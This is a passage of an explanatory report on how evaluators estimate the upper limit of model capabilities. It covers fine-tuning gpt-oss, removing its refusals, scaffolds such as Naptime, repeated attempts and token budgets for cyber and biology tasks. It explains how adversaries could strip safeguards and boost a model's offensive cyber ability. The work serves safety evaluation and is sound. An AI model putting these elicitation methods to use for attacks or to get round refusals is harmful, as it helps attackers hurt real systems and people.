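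They also tried giving the model more computation on the multiple-choice tests by having it answer each question several times and keeping the most common answer. This method, called consensus, did not improve the scores. Voting helps if a model's mistakes are scattered and its correct answers agree, but if the model lacks a fact or has learned something false, the most common answer may still be wrong. This plausibly explains why consensus did not help on questions about obscure practical knowledge.

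### Why did the cyber scores barely move?

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player finds a hidden string by, for example, breaking into a prepared system or decoding a file. They trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges that were at high-school or college level or had no stated level. They used a separate public set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

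The model had a command line and a browser. Solutions to many public challenges are online, so the researchers blocked sites that contained them and pages that contained the hidden string. They saw no cases of the model using the browser to cheat.

After training, gpt-oss did slightly better on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. The model card puts the cyber-trained version 3 percentage points below o3. The researchers also used five simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which the model has to carry out an operation from beginning to end. Every model scored zero on these without hints, so those results can't show whether fine-tuning helped. The paper reports some success with hints, but the model card, which tested the release version, reports none.

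Removing refusals and browsing, which had helped most in biology, helped little on the cyber tests. The original model never refused on these tests, so removing refusals revealed no extra capability. After training, the model still made no attempt to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 per cent.

Most of the failures were in general agentic skills. The model misjudged how long commands would run, made mistakes in calling tools, overlooked hints, and gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that cyber practice did little to fix these problems, because gpt-oss had already received extensive training in general agentic skills.

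Their explanation makes the low score less reassuring about future models. If weak agency was the main obstacle, ordinary commercial training on long computer tasks could raise a successor's cyber score more than training on the 264 challenges did. Some of the failures might be fixable without training. METR advises sorting failures by how easily someone could fix them, so an evaluator would repair a tool-calling error and run the task again, whereas abandoning a good approach is better evidence of the model's limits.

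The researchers tried several other ways to raise gpt-oss's cyber scores, but none added more than four percentage points or brought the model up to o3's level. In one, they trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from a precursor to o3. They suspected that the unfamiliar style of these solutions might interfere, so they also tried having gpt-oss reword them first. Neither version improved the results.

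The researchers then tried best-of-n within a task, with gpt-oss proposing several next actions at each step and selecting one itself. The gains were minor, possibly because the model's selections suffered from the same misjudgements as its proposals. A better selector might have helped more, and the researchers list using a separate model as judge among the methods they did not fully explore.

### How many attempts would it take?

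An adversary can also simply try again. To estimate how far this would get them, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results on the professional challenges:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is now the number of attempts, and α adjusts for similarity between attempts. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. The lower α is, the more often a retry repeats an earlier mistake.

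For example, suppose p is 20 per cent. If attempts are independent, the model would reach 75 per cent after seven attempts. It would need 39 if α is 0.5, and about 440 if α is 0.3. A small error in α can therefore greatly change the number of attempts needed.

The researchers extrapolated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75 per cent on the professional challenges. OpenAI's standard procedure in the model card is 16 attempts per challenge. If the researchers' curve is based on runs of that kind, 367 is more than 20 times the number of attempts in the data. The formula also assumes that the score approaches 100 per cent as attempts increase. If the model can never solve some of the challenges, the real curve will level off, possibly below 75 per cent.

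Whether 367 attempts is a lot depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced group could make that many when searching open-source code for weaknesses on its own machines, but that the number would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, include this difference in their threat model. They allow repeated attempts if the attacker can reset the target, but only one if a failure leaves a trace, for instance by locking an account.

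Fine-tuning may be worth more to an attacker who gets only one attempt. It happens before the attack, and the improved model can then be used on many targets, whereas repeated attempts have to be made again for each new target. For such an attacker, pass@1 after fine-tuning is a more relevant score than pass@367 without it.

### How far could the estimate be too low?

Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the model's maximum, partly because their training sets were small and covered the necessary skills unevenly. The cyber set, for example, had many cryptography challenges but no real-world zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Their scaffolds were also basic. Other researchers have had better results with scaffolds that track progress and hand parts of a task to other copies of a model. Specialised security software or help from other models might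 improve results further.

The third reason is that the researchers did no further pretraining, although many harmful abilities depend more on combining facts about the world than on reasoning. An adversary might make gpt-oss more capable by training it on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The study therefore explored r much more thoroughly than k, apart from the knowledge that the browser could supply.

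All three suggest an underestimate, which matters more in biology than in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues considered even the best released models to be well below High in cybersecurity, so a modest underestimate would probably not have changed the conclusion at the time. The margin was much smaller in biology, where OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High, and METR (2025), which reviewed the method before the release, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. A model that roughly matches o3 after imperfect elicitation might cross the threshold with better elicitation.

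ProtocolQA was especially important because, as METR points out, it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not exceeded the expert baseline. An early version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added protocols with inserted errors to the training data, in line with METR's advice to train on material closer to this test.

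METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR's table shows eight, probably because METR considers one of them only partly addressed. In that one, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set biology and chemistry thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how much safety margin remained.

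The review also had limits. METR's nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It also declined the outside reviewers' suggestion to apply best-of-n to all the evaluations, because it expected little further gain.

METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for legitimate purposes and then publishes the new weights. Someone with less money and skill than the adversary OpenAI assumed could download that model and benefit from all the start-up's work. One adversary's budget is therefore a poor guide to the ceiling, because training can accumulate across several groups, none of which need intend harm.

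OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to judge how much its release would add to what was already available. It fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the competitors, and so underestimated what they could do. This bias strengthens the case that the release would add little, because some competitors scored close to gpt-oss even without fine-tuning. But Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons alone. If each new open model adds only a little to the one before, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of capability without any single release appearing to matter.

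### Do other studies agree?

Wei and colleagues improved a model's cyber skills much more, on a much smaller budget. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, and tested it on challenges from a competition for high-school students. With eight hours on one H100 chip, or the equivalent, they raised its score by more than 40 per cent relative to the baseline. At $2 an hour, that would cost $16.

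Only one of their five methods, self-training, changes the model's weights. The model attempts practice challenges, an automatic check identifies the successful solutions, and the researchers fine-tune the model on those. The other four methods are repeated attempts, more steps per attempt, letting the model rewrite its own prompts, and letting it rewrite its scaffold's workflow. The 40 per cent is therefore evidence of how much a cheap set of enhancements can achieve, not of the effect of fine-tuning.

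The difference from the gpt-oss result probably has several causes. The Qwen model was older, and its challenges were easier, so modest improvements could turn many failures into successes. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning on tool use before testing it on professional challenges. If this explanation is right, additions that take little effort will tend to raise scores less on models whose developers have already trained the same skills. The two studies alone can't confirm this, because they differ in model, test and method.

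The 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5 is consistent with OpenAI's study on removing refusals, and suggests that even a small group could afford to remove them. But the result that Nexairi Mentis reports doesn't cover training in the hazardous domain, so it doesn't show whether a newer open-weight model would gain as little from cyber training as gpt-oss did. The conference version that Wallace and colleagues published in 2026 still reports that fine-tuned gpt-oss falls short of o3.

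The Kimi evaluation also found that the model had dual-use capabilities similar to those of two leading closed models, GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but refused far fewer weapons-related requests. OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was safe to release partly because o3, a stronger closed model, was below the High threshold. The developer of an open model that matches the leading closed models can make the same argument only if those models are also below the threshold.

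## How much do tools and scaffolding raise scores?

Unlike fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding don't change a model's weights, so an adversary can use them even when the developer keeps the weights private. In published tests, their effect has ranged from almost none to raising a near-zero score to a perfect one.

### One run through the agent loop

Suppose Larch, the invented model from earlier, has to find a string of text hidden in a folder of files. The scaffold first sends Larch a prompt that describes the task, lists the tools and gives the format for calling them. Larch can only produce text, so it replies with some reasoning and a proposed action, such as a command to list the files. The scaffold extracts the command, runs it on an isolated computer, and adds the command and its output to a running record. It then sends the record back to Larch, which proposes the next action.

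The record grows with every round, but a model can only read a limited amount of text at once. The scaffold therefore has to manage memory, for example by dropping old outputs or replacing them with a summary. The loop stops when Larch submits the right string, gives up or reaches a maximum number of rounds. In Wei and colleagues' version for cyber agents, an outer loop then clears the record and starts a new attempt, up to a maximum number of attempts.

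A scaffold can make up for a weakness in the model at almost every stage. The prompt can contain a plan that the model would not have produced. A code interpreter does exact arithmetic that the model might get wrong. If the model formats a tool call incorrectly, some scaffolds may end the run, while others return an error message and let it try again. A good summary records what the model has already tried, and an automatic check on the answer shows the model that it hasn't finished.

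Without this help, extra rounds may achieve little. Wei and colleagues found that their agent often got stuck repeating the same command. In long runs, the record could also become too long for the model to read, especially if the scaffold had no way to shorten it.

In the earlier formula, (k × r)^m, a search tool raises k and a code interpreter raises r. A scaffold can also reduce m by doing some steps itself. With k = 0.9 and r = 0.5, a scaffold that reliably handles two steps of a five-step task raises the chance of success from 1.8 to 9.1 per cent.

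In extreme cases, the scaffold can account for nearly all of a system's score. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on a model of only 1.2 billion parameters, using a small program into which the researchers had put nine security flaws. The full system, which also included pattern-matching rules, handwritten test inputs and a tool that detects crashes, found all nine. When the researchers removed the handmade parts, the model triggered none of the flaws and pointed to the right line of code for two. They had tuned the scaffold to these nine flaws over five versions, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would perform on other programs. But the gap between the two results shows that a system's score can reveal almost nothing about the model inside it.

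An evaluator can separate the model's contribution to the score from the scaffold's by running the same scaffold with a weaker model that anyone can already download. If the score hardly changes, restricting access to the stronger model would not stop an adversary who has the scaffold.

### Measuring a gain in units of training compute

Raw scores make enhancements hard to compare, since four extra points may be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise the score as much as the enhancement does. If an unenhanced model trained with compute C scores P(C), and the enhancement raises its score to P(C′), the gain is C′/C.

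For example, suppose a score rises by 5 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and a scaffold adds 4 points. Matching the scaffold would take 10^(4/5), or about 6.3, times as much compute. If each tenfold increase added 20 points instead, matching it would take only 1.6 times as much, and if each added 1 point, it would take 10,000 times as much. A large multiplier can therefore mean that the scaffold is powerful or that scores on the test barely rise with training compute.

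Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five types:

- tools, such as a web browser or a calculator
- prompting, such as showing the model solved examples or asking it to reason step by step
- scaffolding, such as a program that divides a task among copies of the model
- solution choice, meaning ways to generate many answers and pick one
- data, meaning better material for fine-tuning.

"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" found that most of the post-training enhancements it examined improved results on at least some tests by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, although a few made the model about 100 times as expensive to run.

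The researchers reviewed published results and ran no experiments themselves. They usually looked for a small model with an enhancement that beat a larger model without one. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to several tools, beat GPT-3 on mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The tools therefore improved Toolformer's mathematics performance by more than a roughly 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Toolformer showed no clear gain on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

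Some of the estimates are very uncertain. For one question-answering agent, the researchers had only two data points for estimating how scores rise with compute. They estimated that ten times as much compute adds 15 points and that the agent adds 39, which makes the agent equivalent to using 10^(39/15), or about 400, times as much compute. A similar method put a combination of fine-tuning and majority voting at 1.2 million times as much compute on one mathematics test. The researchers considered some of these figures implausible. They also warned that people who publish an enhancement may choose the tests on which it does best.

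The review gives especially little evidence about scaffolds. A plain model can't run code or browse the web no matter how much compute is used to train it, so for many agentic tasks no value of C′ exists. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one agent design with another instead.

The figures are also for models from 2023 and earlier. Developers have since built several of the enhancements into ordinary training, including instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning. An evaluator who multiplied a current model's score by the old gains would count those enhancements twice.

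### Two results from cybersecurity

The best-known example of a scaffold's effect comes from Project Naptime, which Glazunov and Brand (2024) described for Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws. They retested models on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. The original test gave the model a program's source code and asked for an input that would exploit a flaw in it. The model had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning or using tools.

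Naptime gave the model up to 16 steps per attempt, with tools to browse the code, run scripts and observe the running program. It also checked automatically whether an answer worked. On buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data, GPT-4 Turbo had a published score of 0.05. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten.

Glazunov and Brand also reran the original prompt, so readers can separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of repeated attempts. In the second test, advanced memory corruption, the model had to make a program crash. The figures for that test come from a corrected version, with a more sensitive crash detector used in every column.

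| Test and model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Buffer overflow, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

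On buffer overflows, most of the two stronger models' improvement came from the scaffold. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing, probably because it couldn't reliably chain several tool calls together. Scores also depended on the wording of the prompt, which hadn't mentioned that the task was to exploit a flaw. Adding a sentence saying so raised the score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with 20 attempts.

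The rise in the top memory corruption score, from 0.24 to 0.76, is less impressive than it looks. The crash detector alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score, from 0.16 to 0.32. Some programs also had an unintended, much easier way to crash, and once the researchers removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. On the corrected test, the scaffold made little difference to single-attempt scores.

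Glazunov and Brand thought that such tools needed substantial progress before they could help working security researchers. Willison reports in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that, later in 2024, Project Zero used a successor built around Gemini 1.5 Pro to find an unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. With a suitable system around it, a model that had scored 0.01 on the original buffer overflow test could therefore contribute to a real discovery within months.

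Wei and colleagues started from a more reasonable baseline. Their Qwen model already had a scaffold and 20 rounds per attempt, and it solved an average of 58 per cent of the 36 test challenges. A relative improvement of 40 per cent raises that to about 81 per cent, or roughly eight more challenges.

Prompt refinement was the most effective of their five methods. After a failed attempt, the model rewrites its own description of the task to address what went wrong and tries again. A challenge counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, whereas the baseline counts only one attempt, so part of the 40 per cent comes from retrying. Refinement still scored higher than the same number of ordinary retries, though it required one extra call to the model per retry.

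An attacker who gets only one attempt can't refine a prompt this way, but can improve the scaffold beforehand. Wei and colleagues had the model propose new workflows for itself and test them on 54 practice challenges. It found a better workflow than the original, although results varied widely during the search because the average score was the only feedback. The researchers didn't use a stronger model or expert advice, so their result probably understates what a skilled attacker could do.

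### What happens when only the scaffold changes?

Most comparisons of different scaffolds around the same model use software engineering tasks. In SWE-bench and its successors, an agent has to resolve a reported issue in a real code repository, and automatic tests check the result.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that, in older entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 63.4 per cent with nine different scaffolds. Among all models with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 points. Part of this gap is noise or unrecorded changes, since repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points. Scaffolds still mattered almost as much as models. In a statistical fit that separated the two, scaffold effects spanned 37.6 points and model effects 47.9.

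The choice of scaffold makes a smaller but still substantial difference for newer models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent with Claude Code, its developer's scaffold. The paper also cites differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on another version of the benchmark.

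The most careful comparison found that the choice of scaffold had almost no effect on the scores of two of its three models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired the benchmark's faulty tasks and ran three open-weight models through all 642 remaining tasks with each of three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

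| Model | Source | Scaffolds | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | *Coding Agents Have Converged* | 9 | 33.6% | 63.4% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | 2 | 45.9% | 55.4% | 9.5 |
| Inkling | Dan and colleagues | 3 | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Dan and colleagues | 3 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
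| GLM-5.3 | Dan and colleagues | 3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 0.9 |

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 solve nearly every task, which leaves a better scaffold almost no room to show an effect, so this table should not be read as a steady decline. On the 51 hardest tasks, the number solved still varied by only one across scaffolds for GLM-5.3, but it ranged from 41 to 45 for Kimi K3 and from 21 to 32 for Inkling. With one attempt per task, Kimi K3's difference of four tasks could easily be chance, but Inkling's difference of 11 is less likely to be.

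The scaffold had a larger effect on token use than on scores. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent. An adversary with a fixed budget could make about twice as many attempts with Pi, a benefit that the scores don't measure.

Scores on some tasks outside programming depend more on the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models on simulated customer-service tasks, with four scaffolds each. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points, though this is a difference of only four tasks, because each combination was tested on 15. Adding worked examples worked much better for one Claude model than for another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one that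 involves reproducing scientific results.

The same paper found that a scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without changing the total. This matters for a ceiling because an adversary can choose a different scaffold for each task. Suppose that Larch solves 40 of 100 tasks with each of two scaffolds, and 25 of the tasks it solves are the same. It then solves 55 tasks with at least one scaffold, 15 more than with either alone. Larch would also have solved some of those 15 on a second attempt with the same scaffold, so the right comparison is with two attempts using one scaffold.

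### Why are some gains so much larger than others?

Much of the reported gain from scaffolding depends on the choice of baseline. Naptime's 35-fold gain on buffer overflows was measured from a test in which the model was not allowed to reason. Similarly, the gap between the worst and best scaffolds on a leaderboard includes the effect of any flaws in the worst one. An evaluator needs to know how much a determined adversary could raise scores above those from a competent scaffold, and that gain is usually smaller.

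Gains also depend on whether the scaffold supplies what the model lacks. For example, a debugger won't help a model that can't interpret the debugger's output. Browsing probably helped gpt-oss more in biology than in cybersecurity for the same reason.

In 2023 a scaffold might have had to tell a model to plan, keep notes and check its work. Developers now reward models for completing long tasks with tools, and a model that has learned these habits during training needs less instruction. The results for GLM-5.3 fit this explanation, since the scaffold with only a command line did about as well as the more elaborate ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, predicted that models trained for agentic tasks might rely less on scaffolds, though they called the prediction very uncertain.

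If so, the gain from a general-purpose scaffold may first rise and then fall as models improve. GPT-3.5 Turbo was too weak to use Naptime's tools, GPT-4 Turbo could use them but depended on the scaffold to provide them, and some 2026 models need little beyond a command line for ordinary programming. This pattern probably doesn't hold for scaffolds that do specialist work themselves, such as the one Riegler and colleagues built, because those don't depend on the model's skill in the same way.

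Absorption should also be weakest on tasks unlike those the developer trained for. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train models on programming, which is easy to check automatically, and less reason to train them to carry out long projects in hazardous fields, where success is often hard to verify. A model may therefore need little help from a coding scaffold but still gain a lot from one designed for a hazardous task.

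### Do today's scaffolds leave much capability unused?

Those who think they do can point to past underestimates. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no principled method can tell an evaluator whether elicitation has reached a model's best performance, and Naptime is one of their main examples. Nothing in the original score of 0.05 showed that the same model could reach 1.00. Companies also move quickly from one model to the next, which leaves little time to explore what each can do. People will probably be better at using today's models in three years than they are now.

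AgentFlow, a 2026 system that searches automatically for better scaffolds, is more recent evidence for this view. According to Riegler and colleagues, pass rates for one fixed model on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20 to 80 per cent across publicly ranked scaffolds. With an open-weight model, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten. The search ran for seven days on 192 specialised chips, far more effort than most evaluators put into a scaffold. The browser result doesn't show how many of these flaws a simpler scaffold would have found, so it is better evidence of what the whole system can do than of the gain from the search.

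The opposing view is that reinforcement learning has already brought out most of the capability that is easy to elicit. Companies compete to sell coding agents, so if a scaffold could greatly improve a model's programming, someone would probably have found it. In METR's series of GPT-4 agents, the developer's further training improved performance more than METR's work on scaffolds did. Many remaining failures also look like reasoning errors, such as misunderstanding an unfamiliar codebase, which a better scaffold is unlikely to fix.

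People who hold this view can still allow for some unused capability on less familiar tasks. They can assume that, with better elicitation, the model could do as well on a messy hazardous task as it already does on programming tasks of similar length. This gives a cautious estimate without requiring a perfect scaffold. The model's true limit could still be higher, because task length is only a rough guide to difficulty and the model might be unusually good at something nobody has thought to test.

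The evidence favours the second view for ordinary programming but does not settle the question for hazardous work. Swapping one competent coding scaffold for another now changes the strongest models' scores by only a few points on some tests, but those tests are close to what developers train for, and some are nearly saturated. For cyberattacks, the specialised systems suggest larger gains are still possible.

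A more direct test would be to run last year's best model with today's best scaffolds, on the same budget per task, and compare it with current models. If the old model nearly caught up, evaluators would have good reason to expect that today's scores will also look low in a year. If it stayed far behind, most of the progress would have come from training, and the larger risk would be a change in the model itself.

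## What do repeated attempts and larger inference budgets reveal?

An adversary who already has a good scaffold can still spend more on running the model, either by retrying after a failure or by letting a single attempt run longer. Letting a model compute for longer, known as inference-time scaling, has helped most on complex reasoning in mathematics, software engineering and science, according to Bengio and colleagues. On cyberattack tests, models given larger budgets have completed some tasks they had seemed unable to do.

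### Three ways to use many attempts

Suppose Larch has a 30 per cent chance of answering a hard question correctly on each attempt. Its chance of answering correctly at least once in ten independent attempts (pass@10) is then 1 − 0.7^10, or 97.2 per cent, but an adversary gets the full benefit only with a reliable way to check which answers are correct.

Without such a check, the adversary has to use best-of-n and select an answer using their own judgement, a second model or a scoring program. If the selector picks a correct answer in 60 per cent of the cases where there is one, the adversary succeeds 58 per cent of the time.

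Majority vote, the consensus method that did not help gpt-oss in biology, needs no selector, but it only works when matching answers can be counted, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters. It is little use for long plans and computer programs, which rarely come out the same way twice. Voting can also favour a wrong answer. If Larch gives the correct answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, the vote becomes more likely to be wrong as attempts are added, and with many attempts it almost always will be.

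The three measures can differ greatly in practice. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct up to 10,000 attempts at competition mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. The share answered correctly using majority voting or learned selectors stayed at about 41 per cent. An evaluator who reported pass@10,000 would have given a figure more than twice as high as someone without an answer key could achieve with these methods.

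Selectors have probably improved since then. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let newer models submit many answers without telling them which were right. Scoring only the first or last answer, instead of the best one, lowered results on most tests. In a small pilot, having a language model select the answer recovered much of the difference on some of those tests.

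### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

Measuring pass@5 directly would take many separate batches of five attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave a more economical method that is now standard. The evaluator makes n attempts at a task, counts the c successes, and calculates:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of possible batches that contain only failures. Suppose Larch succeeds twice in 20 attempts. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 attempts, and 8,568 of them use only attempts from the 18 failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 44.7 per cent.

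A simpler calculation uses the observed success rate of 10 per cent to get 1 − 0.9^5, or 41.0 per cent. This method gives estimates that are too low on average, because the curve relating the success rate to pass@k flattens as the success rate rises. The formula from Chen and colleagues is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out over many repetitions. Any one estimate can still be far off, since two successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent, and so with a pass@5 between 6 and 85 per cent. The formula also can't estimate pass@k for more attempts than the evaluator made.

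Evaluators have to apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results. If Larch always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others, its pass@5 is 50 per cent. Averaging the success rates first would treat every task as a coin toss and give 97 per cent.

### What do zero successes show?

When a model fails every attempt, the formula gives zero for every k. The true success rate may still be above zero, and an evaluator can calculate how high it could plausibly be. If the rate is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is 5.8 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the success rate after 50 failed attempts is 5.8 per cent.

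At that rate, an adversary who made 100 independent attempts would have a 99.75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This is the worst case consistent with the 50 failures alone, and the true rate may be far lower. To show with the same confidence that an adversary with 100 attempts has at most a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, an evaluator would need about 2,840 failures and no successes.

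Most tests use far fewer attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) often gives a model five attempts at each cyber task. If all five fail, the upper limit on the success rate is 45 per cent, and after ten failures it is 26 per cent. Evaluators can use a limited budget better by spreading it unevenly. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is already precise or stable.

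### When trying again doesn't help

The calculation from 5.8 to 99.75 per cent assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. An evaluator can usually arrange this by starting every attempt from a fresh copy of the task, but an attacker often can't. For example, if an organisation's network doesn't contain the weakness that the model looks for, all hundred attempts will fail.

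Failed attempts may also alert defenders. Suppose each failure has a 20 per cent chance of alerting a defender, who then shuts the attacker out. An attacker whose attempts each have a 5.8 per cent chance of success would then have only about a 24 per cent chance of ever getting in, even with unlimited attempts. Because of the risk of detection, Wallace and colleagues thought that needing 367 attempts with gpt-oss would deter covert attackers.

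A laboratory experiment may take weeks and use up scarce materials, and an amateur may not know whether it worked. A pass@100 score on written biology questions is therefore weak evidence of what an amateur could do in a laboratory, where they might manage two or three attempts.

### How do scores grow with more attempts?

Brown and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in attempts often raised the share of problems solved by a similar amount. On a set of real software repairs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt result from any system at the time was 43 per cent. Current models start much higher on such tests, so repeated attempts can add less.

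Wide variation in task difficulty would explain this gradual growth. A model that solves a task 10 per cent of the time needs seven attempts for an even chance of solving it. It needs 69 if its success rate is 1 per cent, and 693 if the rate is 0.1 per cent. Each tenfold increase in attempts brings another group of harder tasks within reach. The curve flattens only when the model practically never solves any of the remaining tasks.

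Repeated attempts can help more when the model gets feedback. McFadyen and colleagues let a model resubmit answers within the same run, with or without being told whether its last answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Such feedback is realistic when an attacker can run a program to see whether it works, but much less so for open-ended expert advice.

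### How do scores grow with more tokens?

A larger token budget lets a model explore, notice mistakes and recover within one attempt. Until late 2025, a larger budget often made little difference because models lost track of their work or repeated themselves. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran on models from before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and had the scaffold summarise earlier work.

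Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate in AISI's tests. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. Each attempt cost only about $10 on average, and always less than $60, so such testing is expensive because of the number of tasks and repeats.

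Longer tasks need more tokens even when the model works well. AISI's *More compute, more capability* examined the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each of 289 cyber and software tasks. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, and tasks that take an hour needed millions. AISI estimates that week-long tasks need billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these often matter most for assessing severe harm.

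AISI also estimates the length of cyber task, measured in an expert's working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the strongest recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher figure is less certain because it probably involves some extrapolation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, lists the longest task in the suite as 12 hours.

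### One long attempt or ten short ones?

An adversary with a fixed number of tokens has to decide how to divide them among attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any of them solved the task. They also measured how much a model gained from a larger budget than evaluators typically use.

| Test | Typical budget and tested budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget (points) | One long run | Ten short runs, same total |
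|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, the typical budget is tiny, but making it hundreds of times larger still added almost nothing. This may be because thinking for longer can't supply medical knowledge the model lacks. Some of the large apparent gain from ten fresh attempts is luck, because the comparison keeps the best of the ten answers and counts any score above the median as a success. A patient without a doctor's marking scheme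 couldn't tell which answer was best.

Splitting a token budget across several runs helps only if each run is long enough to finish the task. On FrontierMath, ten runs did better than one only when the total budget reached 9 to 10 million tokens, and three of the newest models still did better with a single run at the full budget. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, probably because they are better at recovering from their mistakes. An evaluator therefore can't assume that many short attempts will reveal what one long attempt would.

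### AISI's simulated network attack

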